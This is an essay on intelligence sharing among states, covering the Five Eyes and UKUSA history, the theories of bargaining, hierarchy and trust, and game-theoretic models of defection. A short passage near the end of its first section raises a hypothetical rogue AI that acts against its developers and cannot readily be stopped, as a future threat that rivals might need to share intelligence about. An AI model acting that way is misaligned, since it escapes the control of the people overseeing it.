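# Intelligence sharing among allies and rivals, from the Five Eyes to cooperation between adversaries

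## What states share and what they risk

In intelligence sharing, one state gives another information that it has collected or analysed, usually in secret. Intelligence agencies, such as America's Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), do most of this work, and ministers and presidents do only some of it. *Making International Intelligence Cooperation Accountable* (Born, Leigh and Wills, 2015) traces the practice back at least to the First World War, when British and American army signals units worked together. Today governments share extensively with a few allies, unevenly with a wider group of partners, and seldom with rivals.

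Experts do not agree on what intelligence is. *Why Define Intelligence* (2024), from the US National Intelligence University, includes the historian Michael Warner's remark that "smart and well-meaning people differ." The political scientist James Igoe Walsh, in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* (2007), offers a workable definition: the collection and analysis of public and secret information to reduce policymakers' uncertainty about a foreign policy problem. In the Oxford Research Group interview *Intelligence Sharing* (2018), Walsh emphasized secrecy. The target is hiding something, as North Korea does when it puts nuclear materials underground, and the state that finds it then hides how it did so.

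That second layer protects what intelligence officers call sources and methods, meaning the people, devices and techniques that produce intelligence. In the 1950s and 1960s, Israeli services questioned Jewish emigrants arriving from the Soviet Union and told Washington what they learned about places American agencies could not reach. If a careless recipient had let Moscow find out about the questioning, the Soviet authorities could have stopped the people who knew the most from leaving.

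Raw intelligence is the collected material itself, and finished intelligence is the conclusions analysts draw from it. During the Cold War the United States and China exchanged raw signals intelligence on the Soviet Union, meaning intercepted communications and other electronic signals. European Union members share more finished intelligence with one another than raw. The two kinds are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. Walsh cites Michael Herman, a former British intelligence official, on the point that an intercept means little until someone interprets it. For example, studying dull administrative messages is a classic way to work out which units an army has.

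### How one report crosses a border

According to Born and colleagues, intelligence services most often share information in reply to a partner's question, such as where a suspected terrorist has travelled. Close partners know each other's interests and also volunteer material.

An official must then decide whether to share the report. The American rules for this decision are unusually public, although officials issued the main directive in March 2013 and published it only in October 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence* (2015). Under that directive, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, designated officials in each agency decide, normally within seven working days for a routine request. They may "disclose" a report by showing it to a foreign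 official, or "release" it by handing over a copy to keep. Either way, they must expect an identifiable benefit to the United States and adequate protection for the material. The same office's companion guidance, *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, lists "commensurate information or services" from the recipient among the possible benefits.

The directive also lets American officials, in exceptional cases, share with a recipient whose safeguards are probably inadequate, provided that the expected benefit outweighs the damage a likely compromise would do. This exception is relevant to rivals because it means that distrust makes sharing harder to justify but doesn't rule it out.

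States also sanitise intelligence, rewriting it so that they can share it without showing how they obtained it. If an agency overhears a smuggler on the telephone naming a ship and a date, the sanitised version might report only that a shipment will probably reach a certain port that week. American agencies often do this with a "tearline", a portion of a report that gives the substance of a more secret report without the sensitive sources or methods, according to a directive quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2012). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) requires analysts to write tearlines at the lowest classification that still protects those sources and methods. Even close partners seldom see raw reports from human agents. They get a label describing the source instead, such as "regular and reliable" or "new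 source on trial".

Much material never reaches this stage. The marking NOFORN forbids release to any foreign national, including close allies, and officials face much harsher penalties for sharing too much than for sharing too little. Byman (2025), in *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing With Allies and Partners*, quotes an American official who thought the country had no sharing policies, only "information security policies and information sharing exceptions to these policies".

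The intelligence that states do share usually travels through a liaison officer, whom one service posts to another's capital, or over a secure electronic link. It comes with conditions, the most important of which is the third-party rule, which bars the recipient from passing shared intelligence on without the originator's consent. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a report by the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights, adds that the originator may refuse. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service has used standard wording stating that a document is "loaned to your agency/department in confidence" and that the recipient may take no action that could endanger its sources.

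The rule protects sources and prevents double counting. If Germany gives a report to France, and France passes it to Britain as its own, a British analyst who already has the German version may count one source as two. But most governments also treat their own parliamentary watchdogs as third parties, which keeps shared material from the people meant to check how agencies use it. *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*, a chapter of the European agency's report, names Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden as exceptions.

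The recipient may then misjudge how to use the report. Before June 1985, Indian intelligence warned Canada about a Sikh militant group on Canadian soil and the growing threat to Indian targets. Canada's services had few sources of their own and could not corroborate the reports. They had no long-standing relationship with the Indian services and suspected India of exaggerating. The group then bombed Air India flight 182, killing 329 people. An inquiry later listed the failure to use the Indian intelligence properly among several causes.

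Feedback to the sender is the last and least documented step. The recipient may reply with further questions, its own reports, or criticism. British and American assessment staffs have exchanged analyses for years, a practice Born and colleagues compare to external examiners marking academic papers. Outside such close relationships, the sender may hear nothing and usually cannot find out how the recipient used the material.

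### What a state gains

The plainest gain from sharing is coverage, because no state can watch everything and some partners can go where others can't. Byman gives the example of Iran, where certain American partners have a presence and official Americans have none. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, said that without closer work with Middle Eastern services the United States would be "walking through the Arab world wide open and half blind". Born and colleagues report one estimate that cooperating foreign services supplied as much as 60% of the CIA's intelligence product during the Cold War. That figure is uncertain because outsiders have no good way of checking it, but it suggests that even the largest services need partners.

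Shared intelligence can also corroborate what a government already believes. Walsh points out that such a report has value even when it changes no policy, because ministers learn that the evidence for their policy is stronger.

Dividing intelligence work between states saves money and produces better results. An agent network in one country is usually useless for another, and an analyst who has spent ten years on one language cannot switch quickly. Walsh gives the example of two states watching the same target. One takes high-resolution pictures of its military sites and the other recruits agents inside its government, and together they see more than either could by trying to do both. But each state then depends on the other, and the arrangements that yield the most are also those in which a partner can do the most harm. If the state with the cameras points them elsewhere, its partner may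 have little reliable information on the target's missile production.

The fourth gain is a favour in return, which doesn't have to be intelligence. Large services give smaller ones money, training and equipment. Britain went on sharing with the United States after the Second World War partly in the hope of American help with atomic weapons. Favours can also be withdrawn. The United States cut off intelligence to New Zealand for a time over New Zealand's ban on ships carrying nuclear weapons.

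### Leaking, withholding and distorting

Scholars call it defection when a state breaks a sharing arrangement by leaking what it receives, withholding what it should send, or distorting what it sends.

A recipient may leak intelligence on purpose, perhaps to win influence with a third country, or unknowingly, because one of its officials works for another state. The sender cannot see inside the other service, so it will probably learn of the leak only when something goes wrong, such as an agent disappearing or a target changing its codes. Even then, the leak might have come from the sender's own service.

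Withholding intelligence is even harder to detect, because a state that receives nothing about a missile test cannot tell whether its partner knew and kept quiet or did not know. According to Walsh, a sender may withhold accurate intelligence because it would push the recipient towards a policy that hurts the sender.

A state can distort the intelligence it shares because the recipient rarely sees where a report came from. Agencies hide their sources even from other agencies of the same government, so refusing to name a source arouses no suspicion. The sender can invent a report, slant its conclusions or exaggerate how good the source is. Honest senders sanitise reports for sound reasons, but sanitising also removes the details that would expose deception.

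The "Curveball" case shows that a state can be misled by intelligence it cannot check, even when the partner that shared it may have meant no harm. Curveball was the code name of Rafid Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi defector who told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, about biological weapons programmes in Iraq. The BND sent more than 90 reports to American military intelligence. American analysts did not know who the source was and could not question him or corroborate his claims, yet they gave the reports great weight before the 2003 invasion. Al-Janabi admitted after the war that he had lied. German officials say they passed on clear warnings about him, though late; the American side disputes how far they did. Canada made the opposite mistake in 1985, when it doubted true reports that it also could not check.

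A state cheated in trade or arms control can complain publicly and damage the cheat's reputation, but a state cheated in intelligence sharing would have to reveal the intelligence, or at least that the arrangement existed. Walsh argues that much of what normally sustains international cooperation therefore doesn't work for intelligence sharing, and that some states have instead supervised their partners directly.

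### From integrated agencies to a hotline

Relationships differ in how much of this risk the partners accept. The table puts them in rough order of depth.

| Relationship | What passes between the states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated agencies | Raw intercepts, access to each other's databases, staff working side by side | The Five Eyes: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
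| Supervised partner | Broad exchange, with one state funding and overseeing part of the other's work | The United States and West Germany in the early Cold War |
| Partnership on one subject | Reports on an agreed topic, often terrorism | The United States and several Middle Eastern and South Asian states |
| Multilateral club or analysis centre | Mostly finished assessments | The European Union's Intelligence Analysis Centre |
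| Exchange against a common enemy | Selected material on that enemy | The United States and China on the Soviet Union |
| One-way warning | A sanitised notice of one threat | A tip about a planned bombing |
| Deconfliction line | Just enough to stop two forces colliding or firing on each other by mistake | Two air forces flying over the same war |
| Hotline | Urgent notices | The channel for serious AI incidents that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up |

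Sharing intelligence more deeply makes it less secure. Born and colleagues observe that sharing is generally fuller in small groups, because every additional reader is another possible leak, and Byman finds that states usually prefer to deal in pairs for the same reason. How closely two services cooperate can also vary by subject, and they may work together daily on terrorism while spying on each other's economies.

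Most pairs of states share little or no intelligence, Walsh writes, so they fall below the last row of the table. This is a judgement, since nobody could count them, but the 193 members of the United Nations form more than 18,000 possible pairs, and it would be surprising if many of them had much to exchange. In 2013 the head of France's foreign intelligence service said that it worked with more than 200 foreign partners. A long list of partners is weak evidence of extensive sharing, however, because ties between intelligence services range from daily cooperation to agreements that hardly anyone uses.

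### What outsiders can know

The evidence for all of this comes mostly from American and British documents, and what they show about sharing may not hold for, say, Russia and Iran. Governments release their intelligence files decades late, if at all. Historians can study American dealings with early West German intelligence in detail largely because the US government declassified the papers during an investigation into its links with war criminals.

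More recent evidence comes mainly from scandals and leaks. Born and colleagues describe international cooperation as a "black box" until some details emerged from inquiries into secret prisons and the abduction of suspects after 2001, and from the documents that the American contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. Privacy International reports in *Minimum safeguards on intelligence sharing required under international human rights law* (2019) that most sharing agreements remain secret and that independent oversight is inadequate. Privacy International is a campaign group arguing for a position, but the secrecy is not in dispute.

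The public record therefore contains many failures and quarrels but few successes. According to Born and colleagues, it is widely accepted that sharing has prevented numerous terrorist attacks, but to prove any single case, a government would have to publish the tip and its source. It is just as hard to tell from public silence whether two rivals are cooperating. Israel and Jordan maintained an intelligence relationship well before they made peace in 1994.

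There is least evidence about how rivals would share intelligence on dangers that no pair of them has yet had to face together. One such danger is a rogue AI, an AI system that acts against the wishes of its developers and operators and that they cannot readily stop. If such a system threatened both the United States and China, it is unclear whether they would tell each other far more than they do now or whether each would still fear the other more than the AI.

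## When sharing pays: bargaining, hierarchy and trust

Scholars offer three main explanations for why states share intelligence when defection is so easy. Some treat sharing as a trade, in which a state hands over reports because it gets something worth more in return. Walsh argues that a powerful state can also supervise a partner it distrusts, an arrangement called hierarchy. A third group, drawing on sociology, gives more weight to trust between the people who do the work. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations about a partner whose intelligence is valuable and whose honesty is in doubt, which is how most rivals see each other.

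### Paying for intelligence

In the simplest trade, the two sides exchange reports. But Tuinier, Zaalberg and Rietjens argue in *The Social Ties that Bind* (2022) that most exchanges are lopsided or delayed. One service gives now and hopes for something later. The two sides may also trade different things. When the CIA needed to know about the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan after 2001, it offered partners material from its technical collection in exchange for local expertise. A state with little use for the other's reports can ask for military aid or diplomatic support instead.

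If the likely gains are small, neither side has much reason to risk a leak or a false report. Webb (2010), reviewing Walsh's later book *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* for a CIA journal, recounts two such cases from it. During the Cold War, the United States doubted France's reliability and saw little value in sharing with it, so the two did not build a working intelligence relationship. US sharing with Colombia against drug cartels also stayed limited in the 1980s, because American interest in the problem rose and fell and the United States put fewer resources into it.

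Bargaining explains these cases well. It explains less well how states deal with a partner that is both valuable and suspect, because that partner can accept a higher payment and still cheat.

### Supervising a partner

Walsh's answer comes from the economists Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson, who asked why firms do some work themselves instead of buying it from others. One reason is that a supplier may be able to do great damage by cheating in ways the customer cannot see from outside. A state cannot take over another state's intelligence service the way a firm takes over a supplier, but it can take charge of part of the service's work.

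Walsh expects states to build a hierarchy when both stand to gain a lot from cooperating, defection would be damaging, and the dominant state can accept the burden of supervision. If states see little danger of defection, they should share as equals and avoid that burden.

Partners can protect themselves in five ways. Without any hierarchy, they can share only on subjects where their interests align, and they can specify exactly what each will send. The other three ways give the dominant state influence over its partner's affairs. It can monitor the partner, for example by demanding the raw material behind a conclusion or by vetting staff. It can threaten to withdraw money or intelligence. It can also reshape the partner's agencies through training, equipment and funds.

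The junior partner accepts this because it gets aid or protection, and because the dominant state would not otherwise cooperate. The dominant state has to offer some reassurance too. It can give the junior partner something to withhold by building listening posts jointly with it or relying on it for some coverage.

Walsh tests the theory on American relations with West Germany and Britain in the early Cold War. The United States then knew little about the Soviet military, while some Germans knew a good deal. Reinhard Gehlen, who had headed German army intelligence on the eastern front, led a group of former army intelligence officers who began rebuilding their organisation under US Army supervision. They questioned thousands of eastern Europeans in camps for displaced persons, recruited agents across the Soviet bloc and later ran most of the listening posts with German staff.

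American officials valued the results but did not trust the organisation. Some of its members had been Nazis, which exposed them to blackmail, and Soviet-bloc services might have recruited others. It was also uncertain whether the new West German state would stay on the American side. According to one CIA report, few Germans would hesitate to play Washington off against Moscow if it got them a reunified country on their own terms.

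The Americans therefore kept control. The CIA, which took over from the Army, placed its own people in each of the organisation's departments, received all its reports and insisted on knowing who worked there. It decided what intelligence the organisation should look for and barred it from collecting inside western Germany. US Army counterintelligence secretly watched the organisation. The Federal Republic was founded in 1949 and took over most other government offices, but Gehlen's organisation stayed under American control until shortly after West Germany joined NATO in 1955. It then became the BND, the service that later handled Curveball.

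West Germany got a good deal in return. The United States paid for much of the organisation's work and for listening posts along the border with East Germany. It also stopped insisting on thorough checks for war criminals, and dozens of Gehlen's staff turned out to be former officers of the Gestapo or the SD, the intelligence service of the SS.

American officials worried much less about Britain, whose aims in Europe were close to their own. They knew that Soviet agents had penetrated the British government, but they assumed the American government was just as badly penetrated. When Canada's prime minister told President Truman about Soviet spying in Britain and Canada, Truman replied that there must be similar penetration in the United States. British and American intelligence also overlapped, so a Soviet agent in London might give away only what Moscow was already getting from Washington.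 The United States put no officers in charge of British departments. Walsh still finds some hierarchy in the two countries' post-war agreements on signals intelligence. The agreements set common security rules, American staff worked at British sites, and Washington paid most of the shared costs.

One objection is that the United States occupied part of Germany and could simply give orders. Walsh accepts that the occupation made hierarchy easier to impose, but points out that Washington could have shut the Germans out and collected the intelligence itself. Instead it paid for their help and invested in joint facilities that made it partly dependent on them. This is good evidence that the Americans wanted willing partners, but weaker evidence that Gehlen or the West German government was free to refuse.

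Funding gives a senior partner less control when the junior partner can refuse its requests. Tuinier and colleagues describe how the Dutch domestic security service accepted considerable funding from the CIA in the early Cold War but sometimes turned down its requests. Ethiopia's intelligence service kept considerable leverage over its American backers between 2000 and 2010. In their account, the Soviet KGB came closest to full control in its relationship with the Stasi, the security service of East Germany, a state that owed its existence to Moscow. Webb similarly questions whether Washington's wealth makes it the dominant partner if only a few services in the world can supply what it urgently needs.

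### Trust between professionals

Hierarchy is a way for intelligence services to cooperate without trust. Tuinier and colleagues think that scholars have paid too much attention to calculation and control, and too little to how services come to rely on each other. Supervision takes money and staff, and no service can work out in advance what a long relationship will be worth. Trust, which they define as accepting vulnerability because one has good expectations of the other side, saves some of the effort of supervising and calculating.

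Those expectations depend on whether the partner seems competent, keeps to professional standards and means well. Trust researchers call these qualities ability, integrity and benevolence. During the Second World War, German codebreakers worked closely with their Finnish counterparts, whose skill they admired, but were reluctant to work with the Italians, whom they considered unfit for the job.

Trust of this kind can survive some bad behaviour. In 2013 it emerged that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had broken into the network of the Belgian telephone company Belgacom. Belgium's oversight committee concluded that trust had been damaged and that it was no longer clear which services were friendly. One of the Belgian services nevertheless argued for continuing to cooperate rather than retreating into isolation.

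The fullest evidence on trust comes from *The social ties that bind* (Tuinier, 2025), a Leiden University dissertation that reports interviews with 47 people of 15 nationalities who worked on intelligence cooperation in the European Union. About half worked in national services and half in the EU's own intelligence bodies. The interviews lasted more than 65 hours in total and followed a loose list of questions, so people could raise other matters. Security rules barred recording devices from most of the buildings, so Tuinier took notes by hand and wrote up each conversation soon afterwards.

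The interviewees had a low opinion of the EU as an intelligence partner. Its reputation for competence was poor, and many national officers hardly knew its intelligence bodies. Professional standards helped somewhat, because most staff in those bodies had come from national services and behaved in familiar ways. Benevolence, the sense that colleagues meant well and had a common cause, helped most. Tuinier found that it worked mainly between individuals, who met repeatedly, tested each other with small favours and expected to meet again. Some cooperated with partners who had little to give back, yet still explained their own behaviour in terms of costs and benefits.

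Intelligence officers extended this trust only to those they considered "genuine" intelligence people. They relaxed with them and distrusted the rest of the EU bureaucracy. Tuinier also proposes that cooperation at this working level holds up fairly well through political turmoil but suffers when politicians interfere in it.

Tuinier chose the EU because trust should be easier to see there than in most intelligence relationships, since its members meet constantly and have few adversarial motives. The 47 interviewees were volunteers, who probably liked cooperation more than the colleagues who did not reply. Tuinier accepts that the study cannot prove causes and that its findings do not carry over directly to other cases. It shows that personal trust can sustain sharing between friendly states when the immediate returns are small. No comparable set of interviews has examined whether trust could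 do the same for officers whose governments expect to fight each other.

### A test from the Second World War

Bock (2012), in *Bilateral Intelligence Cooperation*, compared a relationship that thrived with one that declined, to test hierarchy against the idea that democracies share more with each other because they expect each other to follow the same rules. On this view, a democratic government is used to losing one dispute and winning the next within limits that everyone accepts, so it does not abandon a partner over a quarrel. It also presumes goodwill in another democracy and hostility in a dictatorship.

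Both of Bock's cases involve British military intelligence during the war, working with the Soviet Union in one and the United States in the other. Germany threatened all three countries, so differences in the threat cannot easily explain differences in sharing. Bock used the war diaries of the British military mission in Moscow and the monthly notes of British signals intelligence officers in Washington to estimate how often the two sides met, how detailed the intelligence was and how firmly they had committed themselves.

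British officers in Washington worked inside the American signals agencies and had largely uninterrupted access to their counterparts, while those in Moscow saw Soviet officers only at prearranged meetings on prearranged subjects, with minders watching. The exchanges in Moscow became rarer and less detailed as the war went on. The democratic theory predicts this pattern, but it also predicts that Britain would retaliate against Soviet stonewalling. The British mission in Moscow wanted to, but London refused because it did not want to distract the Red Army from fighting Germany.

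The evidence for hierarchy was much weaker. Britain gave the Soviet Union large amounts of military supplies but gained no control over Soviet intelligence. The United States was the stronger partner in its relationship with Britain, but it never tried to run British intelligence. If anything, the British advised the Americans, with one British liaison officer recommending a substantial reorganisation of the US Army's signals agency. Bock looked for Walsh's five safeguards between Britain and the United States and found the two that need no hierarchy. As for the other three, the evidence on monitoring was unclear, the agreements set no punishments, and the Americans did not restructure any British service.

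Two cases cannot settle the question, and these two differ in more than their politics. Bock notes that the British and Americans shared a language, which may explain some of the difference, and suggests studying pairs such as the United States and Germany, democracies with no common official language. Britain also had more reason to expect postwar trouble from the Soviet Union than from the United States, and that alone could have made both sides cautious.

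More recent evidence from public opinion offers some support for the idea that democratic norms matter. In *Democratic Backsliding Damages Foreign Public Support for Security Cooperation*, Inouye, Horiuchi and colleagues report a survey experiment on intelligence sharing, in which backsliding in a partner state reduced public support for cooperating with it. But voters seldom hear about intelligence sharing, and agencies may judge a partner differently.

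Bock and Walsh disagree less than it first appears, partly because they define hierarchy differently. In the 2007 article, Walsh counts common security rules and American funding as hierarchy, whereas Bock looks for one state directing another's intelligence work and sees the wartime agreements as a bargain between equals. Walsh also seems to have moved closer to Bock's view. According to Webb, Walsh's later book treats Britain and the United States as the best example of partners who need little formal structure.

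Bock also points out that West Germany was already subordinate to the United States before the two began sharing intelligence. So was South Vietnam, another of the cases in Walsh's book. The Soviet Union was not subordinate to Britain in 1941. Bock classes it as the weaker of the two, which is debatable, since Britain needed the Red Army too badly to risk offending the Soviets. By Walsh's reasoning, then, hierarchy should not have appeared in Britain's wartime relationship with either the Soviet Union or the United States, because Britain could not have supervised Soviet intelligence without unacceptable consequences, and the United States had little reason to supervise Britain.

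Hierarchy most plausibly works with partners that are valuable, distrusted and weak. A major rival is valuable and distrusted but not weak, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China letting the other post officers in every department of its intelligence service.

### When a partner can prove its claims

States would need less trust and less supervision if they could prove their claims to each other. Jensen (2012) models the difference this makes in *National Responses to Transnational Terrorism*, using game theory, the mathematical study of how parties act when each one's best choice depends on what the others choose.

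Two countries face the same terrorist group, which can carry out one attack. Each country decides whether to pay for defences at home, and the terrorists then choose their target. If only one country has paid, the terrorists attack the other. If both have paid or neither has, they are equally likely to attack either.

For example, suppose that defences cost 10, a successful attack does 30 in damage, and defences halve the chance that an attack succeeds. If neither country pays for defences, each expects to lose 15. But either can cut its loss to 10 by paying, because the terrorists will then attack the other country. Both therefore pay, and each expects to lose 17.5 (10 for the defences and 7.5 in damage), which is more than if neither had paid.

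In Jensen's full model, neither country knows how much damage the terrorists can do. Each has private intelligence about it, either reassuring or alarming, and can send the other a message before both decide whether to defend themselves. Whatever its intelligence, a country would rather its neighbour stayed undefended, so it wants the neighbour to believe that the threat is small.

Suppose first that the neighbour can verify the intelligence, so a country can reveal what it has or stay silent but cannot lie. A country with very reassuring intelligence will reveal it. A country with slightly more worrying intelligence then has a reason to reveal it too, because silence would suggest something worse. The same reasoning applies to each more worrying case in turn, until only a country with the most alarming intelligence has nothing to gain by speaking, and the neighbour can infer that intelligence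 from its silence. Full sharing can therefore last even though each country acts in its own interest.

If the neighbour cannot verify anything, full sharing breaks down. If the neighbour believed every message, a country with alarming intelligence would play down the threat, so the neighbour stops believing reassuring messages, including the true ones. The two may end up telling each other nothing. Each country then has to allow for the chance that the other has seen something frightening and is about to pay for defences, so it pays for its own at a lower level of danger than it otherwise would. If both already thought the threat was serious, they waste even more than they would have with full information.

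Jensen suggests that the United States and Britain are closer to the case with verification, and the United States and Pakistan to the case without it. The difference depends partly on evidence but mostly on relationships. Proving a claim often means revealing the source, and a state will do that only if it expects the recipient to keep the secret, so rivals are less willing than allies to provide proof. Rivals also need proof more, because close partners can rely on reputation instead when being caught in a lie would be so damaging.

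The model leaves out leaks, so it probably makes full sharing look easier than it is. It also assumes that one country's defences push the attack towards the other, which is why each is tempted to play threats down. If one country's precautions protected both, each would be tempted to exaggerate threats instead, and the other would still have good reason to doubt what it heard.

### Why sharing drops so sharply outside alliances

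Jensen's two countries deal with each other only once, but real intelligence services do so for years, and one that cheats may lose everything it would have received later. A simple repeated game with invented numbers illustrates how much this can matter.

Let b be what a state gains from sharing in each period, and g the extra amount it would gain by cheating once. With probability d, its partner catches the cheating and stops sharing for good. The state values a gain in the next period at only a fraction δ of the same gain now. This fraction is low for a government that is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon.

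If sharing continues, its future value is δb + δ²b + δ³b and so on, which adds up to δb/(1−δ). Cheating destroys that value with probability d. A state that thinks only of its own gains will therefore stay honest if

g ≤ dδb/(1−δ).

In these examples, b is 1. An ally might have δ = 0.9 and d = 0.8, since it expects a long relationship and works closely enough with its partner for cheating to be noticed. Its limit is then 0.8 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 7.2, so it would cheat only if it gained more than seven times what a period of sharing is worth. A rival might have δ = 0.5 and d = 0.1, which gives a limit of 0.1 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1, so almost any temptation would be enough to make it cheat. The table also gives the limits when only one of the two conditions changes.

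| | Cheating is easy to catch (d = 0.8) | Cheating is hard to catch (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| The future matters a lot (δ = 0.9) | 7.2 (ally) | 0.9 |
| The future matters less (δ = 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.1 (rival) |

Either change alone cuts the limit to about an eighth or a ninth of the ally's. Because the effects multiply, the two together cut it to one seventy-second. This would explain why sharing drops off so sharply outside alliances, since a rival that is only somewhat worse than an ally on a few counts can have a far lower limit.

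Each of the three explanations also corresponds to a different term in the condition. Aid and diplomatic favours raise b. The CIA officers in Gehlen's departments raised d, and intelligence that the recipient can verify also raises it for false reports. The repeated meetings that Tuinier describes raise δ, because people who expect to work together next year have more to lose.

Real partners cannot follow the game's rule too strictly, because a state can seldom be sure who leaked. Governments that ended a relationship at the first suspicion would soon have few partners left. Tuinier and colleagues recommend a "somewhat forgiving" form of tit-for-tat, in which a partner answers bad behaviour in kind but overlooks some of it. Forgiveness is safer between allies than between rivals, where the chance of punishment is already small and forgiveness lowers it further.

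Rivals have one more problem, because each may gain from the other's harm. Suppose a state counts every unit its rival gains as half a unit lost. If sharing is worth 1 to each of them, its net benefit is only 0.5, and the limit falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The temptation to deceive also grows, because a false report that harms the rival by 4 is now worth an extra 2 to the sender. Sharing is most likely to survive on subjects where hurting the rival would also hurt oneself, as when both are fighting the same enemy.

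## How the Five Eyes partnership works

The Five Eyes partnership grew out of British and American codebreaking during the Second World War. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand still share signals intelligence under an agreement that the United States and Britain signed in March 1946, and have since extended the partnership to other kinds of intelligence. In 2010 the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, and its British counterpart, GCHQ, released papers covering 1940 to 1956, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010).

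*International Partnerships* (2023), a report by the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, is the best public source on how the partnership works now. The committee of British MPs and peers oversees the UK's intelligence agencies. It took evidence from the agencies' heads until November 2021 and removed many details at the government's request before publishing.

### From wartime codebreaking to UKUSA

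The navies were the first to set out how their codebreakers would cooperate, in the Holden agreement of October 1942, according to Lux Ex Umbra's blog post *This date in history* (2005). On 17 May 1943, Britain's Government Code and Cipher School, which later became GCHQ, made an agreement with the US Army that became known as BRUSA.

The text that the U.S. War Department (1943) approved that June committed the two sides to "exchange completely" everything they learned about finding, intercepting and decoding the signals of the Axis armies, air forces and secret services. The Americans took main responsibility for Japanese codes and the British for German and Italian ones. Messages from neutral countries, and from enemy organisations outside the armed forces and secret services, were left for later talks.

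The memorandum recommending the agreement argued that it would give the U.S. Army the experience it needed to stop depending on Britain for codebreaking. An American team would therefore solve German ciphers in Britain, on British machines, while researchers in the United States looked for new ways to attack the ciphers.

By November 1945 both sides had approved the draft of a much broader agreement. The Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945) covers the communications of every country except the United States and those of the British Empire and Commonwealth. The two governments signed the final version in March 1946. It was also called BRUSA until 1954, when it became UKUSA at Britain's request, according to Station HYPO's *Six Decades of Second Party Relations* (2025).

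The 1945 draft has different rules for sharing intelligence and for sharing the methods behind it. The two sides would exchange all their intercepted messages, decodes and translations, along with any foreign code books and equipment they acquired. They would also exchange their traffic analysis, which means studying the pattern of messages without necessarily reading them. Either side could exclude some of this work only if the other agreed. A side could withhold a method or technique without the other's agreement when its special interests required it, but it had to tell the other side and describe what it was withholding well enough to convey its significance.

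This rule addresses the problem that withholding is hard to detect. A dishonest partner could still keep quiet, but an honest one could now protect a secret without appearing to cheat. The two governments took a similar approach to military secrets in general. The U.S. State Department's *Documents Relating to the Exchange of Classified Military Information* include a 1950 policy of full exchange except in a few declared fields, and either government could add a field by notifying the other.

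The rules on outsiders were stricter. Neither side could reveal that the agreement existed, and each needed the other's consent before dealing with anyone else on communications intelligence. A side that got consent had to share the results but did not have to identify the exact channels it had used. Without consent, neither could pass intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially.

Either side could end the whole agreement at any time by giving notice, so the text cannot explain why the partners have stayed.

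### How the other three members joined

The 1945 draft treated Canada, Australia and New Zealand, then self-governing Dominions of the Commonwealth, as neither parties to the agreement nor third parties. Britain would keep the United States informed about its arrangements with them. The United States needed Britain's approval to deal with Australia or New Zealand, but only had to hear Britain's views before completing an arrangement with Canada. Minutes of the USCIB, the board that then ran American communications intelligence, record a January 1947 conversation with a Canadian delegate about a possible agreement between the United States and Canada.

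Canada is usually said to have joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, but they did not become equal signatories. The London Signal Intelligence Board's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a revision that Britain and the United States were still working on in October 1956, repeats that Commonwealth countries other than Britain were not parties. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had given London formal assurances that they would follow the rules on outsiders, distribution and commercial use. They also had to accept the common security regulations without reservation, and Britain would stop collaborating with any country that broke them.

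Canada had its own national centre in Ottawa. The centre in Melbourne was a joint British, Australian and New Zealand organisation with an integrated staff. It came under Australia's Department of Defence but took technical direction from GCHQ. The NSA decided which of Melbourne's tasks it would collaborate on. The NSA and the Melbourne centre exchanged everything they had on those tasks, although each could withhold material in special circumstances. These terms changed later, and the NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* lists a new version from February 1961.

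### Sharing by default

Under the directive that governs most American sharing, an official has to find a reason to release a report. The UKUSA agreement instead makes sharing the default for signals intelligence. Its 1948 appendices, reproduced in NSA's *Tabular comparison*, required each side to make all its raw traffic available "continuously, currently, and without request". Each side also had to tell the other about its priorities and facilities, including planned ones.

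The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament found that the same presumption still applies among all five members. The published report omits how many reports they exchange, but it states that a significant share of GCHQ's signals intelligence reporting comes from Five Eyes partners, mostly the NSA.

The head of Britain's Defence Intelligence told the committee that the partners often think differently about the same material, and that the resulting arguments help them avoid groupthink.

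The partners also divide the work, though less rigidly than during the war. The revised text of the 1950s called it "undesirable and impracticable" as a general principle to make one side solely responsible for a major task. Instead, the agencies were to suggest ways to avoid duplication, and they normally kept exchanging raw traffic so that each could check the other's work.

Today the division mostly follows geography and expertise. The committee removed nearly all the regional assignments from its published report, so it is hard to say who covers what. The chief of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also known as MI6) said the service had no reporting of its own on one unnamed country and relied on the Americans and Australians.

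Being in different time zones also lets the partners work around the clock. Analysts studying satellite and aerial images at RAF Wyton, a base in eastern England, hand urgent work to colleagues in Washington or St Louis and in Canada. Those colleagues pass it on to analysts in Australia and New Zealand, who hand it back to Wyton.

This sharing depends on common security rules, because a leak in one country can expose a source that all five rely on. NSA's *Appendices A-G* (1946) treats protecting the source as supremely important and limits the intelligence to people who need it for their official duties. In 1948 the partners were also standardising their technical terms, layouts and procedures. Common rules on access and handling allow an agency to pass on a report without first negotiating how the recipient will protect it.

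The two countries had stationed liaison officers in London and Washington during the war and, according to Station HYPO, appointed new ones to both capitals in 1946. Under the revised text of the London Signal Intelligence Board, these officers normally had unrestricted access to the parts of the other country's agencies that produced communications intelligence, except those that held material the host was not sharing. Each country could also assign specialists to the other's units. This let each partner see some of what the other was doing, which is rare in intelligence sharing.

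According to the committee, NSA and GCHQ officers now work side by side at several sites, which it does not name. Defence Intelligence also designed Pathfinder, a facility at Wyton, to house staff from all five countries.

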